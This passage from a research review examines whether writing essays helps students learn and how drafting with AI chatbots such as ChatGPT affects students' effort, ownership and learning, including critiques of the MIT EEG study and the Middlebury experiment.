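Some of those negative results are probably due to chance. Even if writing had a true effect of 0.30 SD in every classroom, the writers would score lower than the comparison group in about one in eight studies with two groups of 30 students. Wexler, in *The Writing Effect*, suggests that other negative results are real and come from students who find writing so hard that they have no attention left for the subject. In a pair of experiments Wexler describes, college students who read a text and then wrote down what they remembered recalled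 64 percent of its concepts, while fourth-graders recalled 7 percent. The weaker results for long assignments also fit this explanation. But in the 2020 meta-analysis, elementary pupils gained as much from writing as high school students did, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless teachers gave the younger children easier tasks. Wexler co-wrote a book promoting a method of writing instruction, and so has a stake in the idea that better instruction would fix the problem.

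The average also doesn't show that writing has a unique benefit, because most of the experiments compared it with ordinary lessons. A discussion or a practice test might have beaten those lessons by just as much. The average combines everything from brief notes to extended arguments, so it is weak evidence about essays in particular. Klein and Boscolo describe a 2013 meta-analysis by Hebert, Gillespie and Graham that compared different kinds of writing about a text. Extended writing, which was often argumentative, improved comprehension more than answering questions did, but only on tests that required extended writing. Teachers who want a class to understand a chapter may do as well by assigning good questions.

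This evidence is also limited because the students were schoolchildren. No comparable meta-analysis exists yet for college students. The Institute of Education Sciences is funding one at the University of California, Irvine, through a $1.2 million grant, *Meta-analysis of College Writing Interventions on Writing and Learning Outcomes* (2024). It covers learning as well as writing skill, and the grant runs until June 2027. For now, the best evidence about college students comes from individual experiments, most of them small.

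### Essays against other ways of studying

Writing essays does not seem to be a good way to memorise facts. In *The effect of writing after reading on college nursing students' factual knowledge* (1996), 118 nursing students read a text and were randomly assigned to review it without writing, take notes or write an essay. They took a ten-question multiple-choice test immediately afterwards and again a week later, then repeated the procedure with another text. The note-takers recalled significantly more facts than either the essay writers or the students who wrote nothing. This is not very surprising, since essay writers have to leave out most of the facts.

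Arnold, Umanath and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cognitive processes involved in writing to learn*, tried to find out which part of essay writing helps students learn. One hundred undergraduates studied passages about astronomy in one of four ways: highlighting the text, taking notes on it, putting it away and typing everything they could remember (free recall), or writing an essay from memory. Two days later they took a multiple-choice test and a problem-solving test in which they had to explain their answers.

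The essay and free-recall groups did better than the note-taking and highlighting groups. Both had practised retrieval, which means recalling information from memory instead of looking at it again. Note-taking involves writing but no retrieval, and it worked no better than highlighting. The essay group had also reorganised the material and connected it to other ideas, which should have helped according to the writing-as-thinking argument. But they learned no more than the students who had just typed out what they remembered. Weinstein adds in *Not All Writing Leads to More Learning* that the essays took much longer, and calls the extra time "essentially wasted."

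That is a little harsh. In the experiment, students whose responses were more like essays did better on the tests, so reorganising the material may have helped, although stronger students may also write better essays. Both essays and free recall helped students more if they were good at identifying the structure of what they read. The students also wrote only about two short passages that the researchers had chosen, so the experiment left out most of what a writing course means by composing. Still, the result weakens the case for assigning short essays mainly to help students remember the reading.

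Other experiments also suggest that retrieval matters more than writing:

- Spirgel and Delaney ran five experiments on summarising, which Weinstein describes. They varied the length of the text, whether students could look at it while they wrote, and the type and timing of the test. Writing a summary never beat rereading.
- In *The Read-Recite-Review Study Strategy*, college students who read a text, recited what they remembered and then reviewed it recalled more than students who reread or took notes, both immediately and a week later. On problem-solving questions about longer engineering texts, they beat the students who reread and tied with the note-takers.
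- Blunt and Karpicke found in 2014 that students who practised retrieval did better than students who restudied the material, whether they wrote paragraphs or drew diagrams of the concepts.

Most college essays are open-book, meaning that students write them with the readings in front of them. *Two routes to the same place* (Arnold, Eliseev and colleagues, 2021) compared open-book essays with essays written from memory, first with 54 undergraduates who wrote both kinds and then with 114 who wrote one or the other. The open-book essays were longer, took more time and struck readers as better. But two days later the students had learned the same amount from both kinds, although they believed they had learned more from the open-book essays. A likely explanation is that students cover more of the material when they can look at it, and that this makes up for the lack of practice at recalling it.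 Like Baaijen and Galbraith's keystroke study, these experiments suggest that the quality of an essay is a poor guide to how much its writer learned.

### Writing against thinking and talking

These experiments don't show whether students need to write at all, because people can also retrieve and organise ideas silently. Few researchers have tested this. *Cognitive Processes in Writing-to-Learn* (Peters, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Southampton, describes the largest test, which Drabick and colleagues published in 2007. During a 14-week psychology course, 978 undergraduates spent five minutes a week either writing about a topic or just thinking about it. Those who wrote did better on a multiple-choice exam at the end.

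Peters ran a more controlled version online with 116 students. They read a text about solar activity or about deserts and savannas for ten minutes, then spent fifteen minutes on an essay or a free recall, either typing it or composing it in their heads. Two days later, those who had typed scored about 0.4 SD higher on short-answer questions that required them to connect several facts. The two groups did equally well on multiple-choice questions. As in Arnold and colleagues' 2017 experiment, essays worked no better than free recall.

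This is some of the best evidence that putting words on a page adds something to thinking, but it is fragile. Of several test scores, only the short-answer result was significant, and it was close to the usual threshold for significance. Of the 195 students who began the study, 79 dropped out or missed the deadline for the second session. To keep the silent students on task, Peters also interrupted them every minute and had them type the first word that came to mind. This could easily have made it harder for them to compose an essay in their heads.

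Peters also asked students to rate their knowledge of the topic on a seven-point scale before and after the task. Ratings fell by 0.90 points among those who typed and by 0.38 among those who only thought. Students evidently realized through writing how much they did not know. The lower ratings were probably more accurate, since students who rated their knowledge higher two days later tended to score higher on the short-answer questions. Metacognitive prompts might also help because students who notice a gap in their knowledge can try to fill it. But a student who hands in the essay and never returns to the topic may gain little from noticing the gap.

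One possible reason for the difference is the visible record that Emig emphasized. Peters cites experiments in which people wrote with invisible ink and found it more demanding because they could not see what they had already written. A few studies have compared writing with speaking and found that people understood or remembered more after writing. These studies are stronger evidence for Emig's claim than most, because speakers also have to put their ideas into words, but there are too few to settle the matter.

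### Essays that make students combine sources

The kind of essay can matter as much as the decision to assign one. In *Developing understanding while writing essays in history*, the psychologists Voss and Wiley separated learning, meaning recall of a text, from understanding, meaning the ability to relate its parts to each other and to other knowledge. Some students read a textbook chapter, and others read the same material split into eight separate sources in random order. Each student then wrote either a narrative or an argument (Annenberg Learner, 2019). Students who wrote an argument from the separate sources understood the material better than those who wrote a narrative.

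*Constructing Arguments from Multiple Sources* (Wiley and Voss, 1999) extended this work in two experiments that also included summaries and explanations. Students who argued from several sources wrote the most integrated essays, with more causal links and less material copied unchanged. According to TIE Online, the researchers counted a sentence as reworked if it combined two or more pieces of information from the sources or joined them to a new claim or fact. These students also did better on tasks that required drawing inferences and recognising analogies.

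This is the best support in the older college research for the idea that composing produces understanding, because the tests required connections that students had to make themselves. It fits the distinction between knowledge telling and knowledge transforming, since a writer can follow the order of a textbook chapter but has to create an order for eight loose sources. But every student in these experiments wrote something, so the experiments show that students learn more from some essays than from others, not that they learn more by arguing on paper than in a seminar.

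Peters found a similar pattern with 40 university students who read two texts. Those who wrote down what they remembered then rated their own knowledge lower, as in the earlier experiments, but those who wrote an essay combining the texts did not. Combining the texts may have given them enough new understanding to offset the gaps they noticed. However, the sample was small, and a steady rating could also mean that they noticed fewer gaps.

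However, changing the assignment does not reliably change what students do. In *To Write or Not to Write*, Penrose (1992) had 40 college freshmen read one text to write about it and another to study it, thinking aloud as they worked. This is one of several studies from the period in which, according to Klein and Boscolo, many students interpreted the tasks in ways the teacher or researcher had not intended. In *The Role of Task in the Development of Academic Thinking*, Greene gave students in a college history course two assignments based on sources. The students understood the assignments differently but learned the same amount from both.

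Writing arguments helped students learn more than other kinds of writing in some experiments but not in others. Klein and Boscolo think this is because some students who are assigned an argument list facts instead of weighing evidence. Studies occasionally find that students learn more from one assignment than another, but they more consistently find that, among students given the same assignment, those who do the reasoning it calls for learn more. In one experiment, students asked to explain something by analogy learned more if they compared the features of the two things. Teaching students how to do this kind of reasoning has produced significant and sometimes large gains in learning, including among low achievers. But a national survey suggests that most American secondary teachers do not teach it when they use writing to help students learn.

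## What happens to a student's thinking while AI helps with a draft?

Researchers can't observe a student's thinking directly, so they study how AI changes drafting by recording electrical activity at the scalp, time spent, prompts sent to the chatbot, and what writers say about their effort and whether the essay feels like their own. Most of these studies are small, and the best known has received more attention than its results justify.

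### Relief or loss

Cognitive offloading means passing a mental task to an outside aid. People did it long before AI, usually to their benefit. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of calculators, satellite navigation and the internet, which take over work that people find tiring or often get wrong.

Whether a writer should welcome the saved effort depends on what the effort was for. In the *Antigone* example, software that fixed the student's spelling would have spared him routine work, while software that rewrote his thesis would have done the reasoning he learned from. Both make the essay easier to write, so we can't tell which kind of help students got just from a finding that AI reduces effort. It also depends on the purpose of the course, since wording a sentence may be routine for a history student who already knows what she means, but it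 is what students in a language class need to practise.

Cash and colleagues make a similar point about a mathematics problem. A student can have AI submit the answer, read through AI's solution, ask for an explanation as well, or only ask how to begin. Because people acquire skills through practice, Cash and colleagues expect that students who offload all of the work will not acquire the skill. They think offloading can also weaken a skill that someone already has, and cite a study of endoscopists, who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous. These doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before an AI detection tool was introduced, and in 22.4 percent when they worked without the tool in the three months afterwards. The study looked back at existing records, so differences between the patients could explain some of the drop. First-year students also differ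 from experienced doctors because many of them have not yet acquired the relevant skill.

Cash and colleagues are less worried about basic abilities such as attention and working memory. These barely improve with training, so they may not decline much from disuse either, although nobody knows what decades of offloading would do.

### The EEG study

Much of the public argument about AI and thinking goes back to one experiment at MIT. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a web search engine and one with no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions under the same condition while wearing an EEG headset. They had 20 minutes per essay and a choice of prompts from the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

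Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the tiny voltage changes that occur when large numbers of neurons are active together. It shows when activity happens to within milliseconds, but only roughly where. Researchers usually divide the signal into frequency bands, including theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30).

Kosmyna and colleagues used these signals to calculate connectivity, a statistical measure of how well activity at one electrode predicts activity at another shortly afterwards. Strong connectivity suggests that different parts of the brain are exchanging information, but it does not show what that information is, or whether the person is planning an argument or looking for a key on the keyboard.

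People who wrote without tools had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, search users came next, and ChatGPT users had the weakest. In interviews after the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also reported the least ownership of their essays.

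In a fourth session, 18 of the 54 participants returned to topics they had written about before, but with conditions swapped. Nine former ChatGPT users now wrote unaided, and nine people who had written unaided now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced alpha and beta connectivity, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as "under-engagement". The new ChatGPT users remembered their essays better, and their brain activity resembled that of the search users.

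The researchers used the term "cognitive debt" for the possibility that saving effort now harms a writer later. Only the fourth session can support that idea, because the other three compared people while they were using different tools. But the people who had always written unaided had practised doing so in three earlier sessions, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study. The former ChatGPT users' lower connectivity might therefore come from less practice with the task rather than a lasting effect of ChatGPT.

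### What the critics found

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the team for starting important research but criticize much of the analysis. They calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the less demanding and more usual standard of 80 percent, the same calculation gives about 100 participants, still nearly twice as many as the study had. The fourth session had 18 participants, and some comparisons between essay topics relied on two to four essays per group.

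The statistics are also hard to check. Kosmyna and colleagues seem to have run a separate test for each pair of electrodes, up to a thousand tests. Even if the tools made no difference, a thousand tests at the usual threshold would produce about fifty significant results by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this when they made multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how strictly or consistently.

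The study also defines a "significant connection" as one that was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of these connections does not measure how strong anyone's connectivity was overall. According to Stanković and colleagues, ChatGPT users had more of these connections in the beta band than the group without tools, and they had stronger connectivity than search users in some bands.

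The paper also contradicts itself in places. In the results for the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had just switched to ChatGPT, but the discussion reports the opposite. This discrepancy is serious because the memory findings are one of the main reasons to believe in cognitive debt. The discussion also reports higher satisfaction among people without tools, although their ratings never reached those of the search users.

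In the Brazilian critique *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, Evangelista (2026) argues that better statistics alone would not fix the study, because some of its problems come from its assumptions about knowledge. Even without accepting that whole argument, the EEG results are hard to interpret. Someone writing alone types and plans for most of the 20 minutes, while a ChatGPT user spends some of that time reading, waiting and copying. Different activities should produce different brain signals, even if both people think equally hard about the topic. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation.

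The team does not seem to have published a reply to Stanković and colleagues, but it had already tried to restrain media coverage of its study. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to write that chatbots make people "dumb" or cause "brain rot", and explained that they had released the paper before peer review because the subject was urgent. Kosmyna also said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that the study cannot show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term. These warnings are fair, though the paper's own abstract encourages bolder readings by describing ChatGPT users as having "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels."

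The gap in quoting is the result that best withstands the criticism. Fifteen failures against two is far too large a difference to be due to chance, even with 18 people in each group, but its meaning is less clear. People may remember their own sentences better than copied ones, and AI-generated sentences may be more complicated and so harder to repeat. Someone who can't recite a line may still be able to explain the argument. Stanković and colleagues point out that the researchers asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers, which would have been much better evidence of thinking.

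The search users quoted their essays about as well as people who had no tools, even though they too had outside help. This counts somewhat against the idea that people think less the more help they get. It fits better with the argument that writing is a way of thinking, since someone who looks up facts still has to compose the sentences.

### Metacognitive laziness

Fan and colleagues had already raised a related worry in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), where metacognition includes planning, checking one's work and noticing confusion. They randomly assigned 117 university students to get essay help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing-analysis tools, or to get no extra help. The students with ChatGPT improved their essays most, but they didn't learn more about the topic or get better at applying it elsewhere.

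The researchers also logged what students did on the screen and found that the groups differed in how often, and in what order, they planned, read and checked their work. The researchers suggested that students who can ask a chatbot what is wrong with an essay may stop asking themselves. Calling this "laziness" is harsh, especially since the groups reported similar motivation afterwards. A log of clicks also misses any checking that students did in their heads. Still, the study identifies a particular activity that students might be handing over, which the EEG recordings can't do.

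Bhat and colleagues (2026) describe much the same risk at an earlier stage of the work, when writers evaluate and expand on AI's ideas before developing their own. They call this "reactive writing". Galbraith's theory points to the same risk when a suggestion appears before the writer has tried to write the sentence.

### Letting the writer go first

One remedy is to have students make their own attempt before AI writes anything. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with 398 adults recruited online, not college students. The participants' average age was about 36, and nearly all had a degree. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the study used Google's chatbot, Gemini. Participants read summaries of four sources on the four-day workweek and wrote an argument of at least 200 words.

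The chatbot had two modes. In tutoring mode it guided the writer without producing the essay, and in drafting mode it wrote text on request. One group had no AI, and a second had drafting mode from the start. A third group began in tutoring mode and could use drafting mode only after software detected a position and at least one supporting point in their own draft. For a fourth group, drafting mode opened after the same delay as for someone in the third group, regardless of what the writer had done by then. The fourth group was meant to separate the effect of making an attempt from the effect of waiting.

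Afterwards everyone checked eight AI-written passages about the same sources, half of which contained errors, without AI help.

| When drafting mode opened | People | Writing time (minutes) | Prompts sent | Share of essay copied from AI | Checking time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI at all) | 99 | 22.6 | – | – | 21.0 |
| At once | 98 | 23.3 | 3.4 | 47% | 22.2 |
| After the writer's own position and point | 107 | 28.0 | 7.7 | 27% | 17.4 |
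| After a copied delay | 94 | 27.6 | 5.4 | 25% | 20.3 |

People who had to write a position before they could get an AI draft spent almost five minutes longer on the essay than people who could get one at once. They sent more than twice as many prompts but copied much less of the chatbot's text. They also rated their effort higher (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale). Many seem to have lost interest in having AI write for them, since only 46 of the 98 who unlocked drafting mode ever sent it a request.

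The copied-delay group wrote for just as long and copied just as little as the group that had to make an attempt first, even though most of its members had not yet stated and supported a position when drafting mode opened, and sixteen still had a blank page. Both groups started with a chatbot that acted as a tutor, and this may have done more to make people think than the requirement to make an attempt. The comparison is a little rough, because Su and colleagues recruited the copied-delay group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its members from getting drafting mode at all.

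Ratings of effort are ambiguous in the same way as brain activity, because extra effort might go into the argument or into prompting a chatbot that doesn't readily help. Frustration did not differ significantly between the groups, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. People with a drafting chatbot wrote for about as long as people with no AI, but those totals don't show how they divided the time between reading, copying and working out a view.

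The checking task comes closer to measuring thought. People who had gone first finished it almost five minutes faster than those who could get a draft at once, with no loss of accuracy. There are two possible explanations, but neither accounts for all the figures. Su and colleagues suggest that people who had gone first had already done the work of understanding the sources. If so, people who wrote without any AI should also have been quick, but they took 21 minutes. Total time was about 45 minutes in every group, so people who had gone first may instead have hurried through the checking because they had spent so long on the essay. However, the copied-delay group had spent just as long on the essay and did not speed up as much.

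Going first did not clearly make people better at finding errors either. Overall accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in all four groups. When people in the go-first group spotted an error, they identified its type 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for those who had drafting mode from the start. Across all the flawed passages, including those where people missed the error, the rates were 44 and 38 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

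Su and colleagues cite two other experiments on timing. Qin and colleagues (2025) found that writers who came up with ideas alone before getting AI help had more original ideas than writers who had AI from the start. Zhi and colleagues (2026) found that early access to AI helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time but could impair it when they had enough. This is another reason to be cautious about the EEG study, where some participants complained about the time limit. A student with a week to write a paper may use a chatbot quite differently from someone with 20 minutes, though perhaps not if the student starts the night before.

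### Rationing AI, and choosing what it helps with

Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study, *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, that limited how much AI some students could use. The 24 participants, all students at the University of Minnesota, wrote at least 300 words on whether colleges should encourage students to study what interests them or what leads to jobs. Eight had no AI, eight could use it as much as they liked, and eight could send only three prompts to a chatbot that gave short, general advice.

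Students with limited AI access spent 35 percent of their prompts on major revisions, while those with unlimited access spent 36 percent on minor ones, such as synonyms and grammar. It makes sense that people save scarce prompts for bigger problems. Even so, six of the eight students with unlimited access began writing by themselves, and on average their group spent the longest on the task, at 30.4 minutes compared with 27.8 for limited access and 22.5 for no AI. Two writing consultants gave the three groups almost identical grades, between 88 and 90 percent.

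Christenson and colleagues put the most emphasis on their result about ownership. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The other six in that group were unsure. This is very weak evidence, because a gap this large would turn up about three times in ten even if the type of access had no effect on ownership. The two chatbots also gave different kinds of advice, so the limit on prompts might not be the cause even if the gap is real. Christenson and colleagues present their figures as descriptive for this reason, and the study is best read as a source of ideas for larger experiments.

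Feelings of ownership are an indirect measure of thinking, however large the study. A student may hesitate to call an essay her own because she did little of the reasoning, or because she did all of it but worries about the rules on AI. Stanković and colleagues similarly point out that ChatGPT users in the EEG study who claimed less ownership may just have been reporting accurately who wrote the text. Ownership also does not reliably follow the amount of copying. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, people who could get a draft immediately copied far more than people who had to go first, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they would publish the essay under their own name.

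Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, varied the stage at which AI helped and measured students' self-efficacy, their belief that they can do a task, on a scale from 0 to 100. They recruited 21 Korean undergraduates and lost eight who didn't attend or didn't follow the instructions. Each of the remaining 13 wrote two short arguments with ChatGPT's help on ideas only, on sentences only, on both or on neither.

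Confidence fell from the first essay to the second for all five students who got help with sentences, by an average of 5.7 points. Song and colleagues suggest that the students felt worse about their own prose after comparing it with the chatbot's polished version. Most of these students had pasted in a complete draft and asked for a general revision, so they would have seen both versions. Confidence rose by an average of 11.1 points among students who got help with ideas, but there were only two of them, and one accounted for most of the rise. Song and colleagues call these results exploratory, and they are too weak to guide a teacher's choice between the two kinds of help.

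Even if the pattern held up, it would not show that students think more when AI supplies the ideas. The writing-as-thinking argument gives some reason to expect that they think less. The two students in this group discussed and clarified their ideas with ChatGPT before drafting alone, which is close to using it as a tutor. Asking ChatGPT for a list of arguments and picking three would also count as "help with ideas", but a student who did that might think much less.

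Confidence can also depend on having AI available. The four students who got help with both ideas and sentences had the highest average self-efficacy, at 82, although several said the text did not sound like them. The two students without AI averaged 62, mainly because one, who was used to writing with AI, gave very low ratings and found it hard to write alone.

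## Do students who write with AI learn less about their subject?

More than a dozen experiments have compared how much students learn about a subject with and without AI, using tests taken without AI. On average, students who had used AI did slightly better. But the results range from clear harm to large gains, and few of the experiments involved writing an essay. The most informative essay experiment took place at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont.

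### The Middlebury experiment

For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes recruited 211 undergraduates in spring 2025, advertising the experiment only as a study of learning. Each student got one of three technical topics: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Most knew little about it and answered 30 percent of the questions correctly on a short initial test. They then had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an analytical essay of about 500 words. One essay question was which of three barriers to carbon capture was most important to overcome first, and why.

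Everyone received a short introductory text and could search the web. In half of the computer rooms, students could also use generative AI, and ChatGPT was open and logged in on every screen. In the other rooms, proctors enforced a ban on generative AI. Contractor and Reyes told both groups to work as they normally would on a college assignment.

Immediately after, all the students took a five-question test without any aids. About a week later they returned for a ten-question test and a 20-minute essay on a new question about the same topic, again without aids. They had not known more tests were coming, and none said they had studied for them. Correct answers and good essays earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes, so students had some reason to try.

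| Outcome | Average without AI access | Gain from AI access | Gain in SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test, same day | 56.3% correct | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Unaided test, a week later | 50.0% correct | 3.9 points | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay written while AI was available | 5.50 out of 10 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Unaided essay, a week later | 4.47 out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.083 |

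The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI access made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and neither of the later results meets that threshold. Both results are in the same direction, but they come from the same students, so they are not independent evidence. The gains are also modest, at about a third of a question on the five-question test and four-tenths of a question on the ten-question test.

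These figures show the effect of being allowed to use AI. About a third of the students with access never sent ChatGPT a prompt. If access made no difference to those students, the gain among those who used it was larger, about 0.41 SD on the same day and 0.30 SD a week later.

The first essay is poor evidence of learning, because ChatGPT wrote some of it. An AI detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the text in the AI group than in the other group. In the essays written a week later, that difference had disappeared, but the AI group's were still slightly better. The largest gain was in their use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD, p = 0.018), which suggests that these students remembered more material they could use in an argument. Contractor and Reyes had instead expected AI to harm learning, according to the Addison Independent's *Research at Middlebury reveals nuanced story about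 AI use* (2026).

They also checked whether AI made the essays more alike, and found that it didn't. They used software that represents the meaning of each essay as a list of numbers, then calculated how closely each essay matched others on the same prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.788 without AI and only 0.003 higher with it. There was no difference a week later either. But this measure mostly reflects what an essay is about. Essays on different questions about the same topic scored 0.72, so two students who reached opposite conclusions could still get a high similarity score.

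### What the students asked ChatGPT to do

The researchers kept the chat logs, so they did not have to rely on what students said about their AI use. Among students with access, 56 percent asked ChatGPT to explain a concept, 29 percent had it draft text, 23 percent had it edit text and 16 percent asked it for a summary. Only 17 percent later said they had used it for drafting. The surveys of student AI use could suggest such under-reporting but not confirm it.

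Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. Students without AI reported spending 53 percent of their time on writing, which included taking notes, organising ideas, drafting and editing. Students with AI reported spending 5.3 percentage points less of their time on writing (p = 0.028) and 4.4 points more on reading and searching (p = 0.050). Each difference amounts to less than two minutes on average.

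A research assistant then read each log and sorted the ChatGPT users by whether they had worked with the chatbot, had it do the work for them, or both. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and all the students who had no AI.

| How students used ChatGPT | Students | Test, same day | Essay with AI available | Test, a week later | Unaided essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
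| Tutoring use only | 46 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Delegation only | 7 | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who only delegated to ChatGPT handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. There were only seven of these students, 9 percent of about 75 ChatGPT users. This count matches the comparison on the first test, which covers 111 students, 104 of whom had no AI.

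With seven students, the margin of error on the later essay runs from about 1.0 SD worse than the students without AI to 0.7 SD better. The fall of 1.64 SD between the two essays is statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it isn't evidence that delegating harmed learning. ChatGPT largely wrote the first essay and the student wrote the second, so we would expect a fall if ChatGPT simply wrote better than the students did. Evidence of harm would require the delegators to do clearly worse than students who never had AI, and neither of their later scores clearly differs from that group's.

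Which students count as delegators is also uncertain. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same conversations, it counted 18 delegators instead of seven. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the groups may have differed from the start. Before the session, the seven delegators had answered 43 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27 percent for students who used ChatGPT only as a tutor.

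A large share of AI text in an essay doesn't always mean that the student learned little. The students who used ChatGPT both to write text and to explain things had the highest scores on the same-day test, though the detector flagged more than half of their writing. They also spent about as much time reading and searching as the tutoring group. A teacher who looked only at their essays would probably have guessed that they had learned very little.

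### Why delegating an essay might reduce reading too

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with an economic model. In the model, a student divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both produce knowledge, but writing also produces the essay, which is better if the student knows more. So even a student who cares only about the grade has to learn something to get it.

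A student who uses AI as a tutor can ask what a confusing paragraph means, so they learn more from each page and have more reason to keep reading. If ChatGPT writes the essay, knowing more about the subject can't improve the grade, so the student puts less effort into reading as well as writing. Any tutoring the student gets also has less effect, because understanding the topic better no longer leads to a better essay.

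To illustrate the model, Contractor and Reyes set each of its basic quantities to 1. Their formulas then give the following results:

- A student without AI puts 2 units of effort into research and 3 into writing, and gains 5 units of knowledge.
- A student who delegates the essay and gets no tutoring puts 1 unit into each and gains 2.
- If tutoring doubles what each unit of research teaches, a student who delegates gains 5, the same as with no AI at all.
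- A student who gets that tutoring and still writes the essay gains 11.

The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows that students who delegate their writing can also learn less from research. The untutored student who delegates the writing loses 3 units of knowledge, one of them from doing less research.

The model also predicts that the students who delegate will be those who care less about learning the subject or have more pressing uses for their time. They may delegate even if the AI essay is somewhat worse than their own would have been, because it saves effort.

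Contractor and Reyes designed the model to explain results they already had, so its fit with those results is not independent evidence for it. One of its further predictions held up, as delegators spent about 32 percent less time reading and searching than the tutoring group (p = 0.010), although this result again depends on seven people.

### How much weight the result can bear

Part of the same-day gain came from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test, perhaps because they still had ChatGPT open. The share who admitted using unauthorised help was 9.6 percentage points higher in that group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that violations account for 17 to 22 percent of the gain. Excluding students who admitted cheating reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, while excluding those whom proctors caught reduces it to 0.24 SD. Nobody reported or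 observed any cheating a week later, so the later results are more trustworthy in this respect, although their p-values are higher.

The essay results have also changed between drafts of the paper. In a March draft, Contractor and Reyes (2026) reported that students with AI wrote longer essays in simpler language and got higher ratings for them. The July version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* said that essay quality "changes little" while students have AI. By October, the paper reported a clear gain in quality and no significant difference in length or readability. The same-day test result barely changed across the drafts (0.25, 0.27 and 0.28 SD), so it deserves more confidence than the essay scores.

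The most important limitation is that students who stopped writing early still had to stay in the room, and most used the full 35 minutes. In an ordinary week, they could move on to something else as soon as the essay was done. Contractor and Reyes say that, for this reason, their findings do not mean that wider use of AI will increase learning overall.

The experiment was also a single session on a topic unconnected to any course, and the students used GPT-4o, released in 2024. Chatbots in late 2026 explain things better, which in the model makes delegation less attractive, but they also write better essays, which has the opposite effect. It is therefore hard to say how the experiment would turn out today.

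The gain is close to what other researchers have found. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. Most of these studies were in medicine, coding, mathematics or languages, and many used specially designed tutoring software, so the average is weak evidence about essays. But it is more credible than the best-known earlier estimate. In 2025, Wang and Fan combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT had moderate to large benefits for students. The National Education Policy Center reports that the journal has since retracted their paper.

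### Chatbots against notes and web searches

AI looks worse when researchers compare it with a more active way of studying. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues studied 14- and 15-year-olds at seven English schools. Each pupil spent 10 to 15 minutes reading each of two history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. All of them studied one passage with only a chatbot, which could explain words and ideas or summarise. For the other passage, some pupils took notes without the chatbot and others took notes with it. Three days later the pupils took an unannounced test, and the researchers analysed the results of 344 of them.

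Pupils averaged 10.8 out of 20 on factual questions when they took notes, compared with 8.8 when they used only the chatbot (a difference of 0.44 SD). On questions that required them to connect different parts of the text, they averaged 4.9 out of 12 with notes and 4.0 with only the chatbot (0.38 SD). They also scored higher when they combined notes with the chatbot than when they used the chatbot alone, but by only 0.13 SD on the factual questions and 0.14 SD on the others.

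The pupils used the chatbot mainly to understand the passage, so this is evidence that using a chatbot as a tutor can be worse than writing something yourself. No group simply read the passage, so we can't tell from this experiment whether using the chatbot was better or worse than reading alone. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the experiment took place in 2024. Pupils spent a minute or more longer on the passage when they took notes, but the researchers found that this extra time did not explain the difference.

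Several studies have compared chatbots with web searches. In an early one, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found that students who gathered information with a chatbot made less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but their scientific inquiry was shallower. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from AI summaries reported shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, even when both had seen the same core facts. Melumad and Yun think this is because searchers have to open, compare and combine sources themselves, while a chatbot does this for its users.

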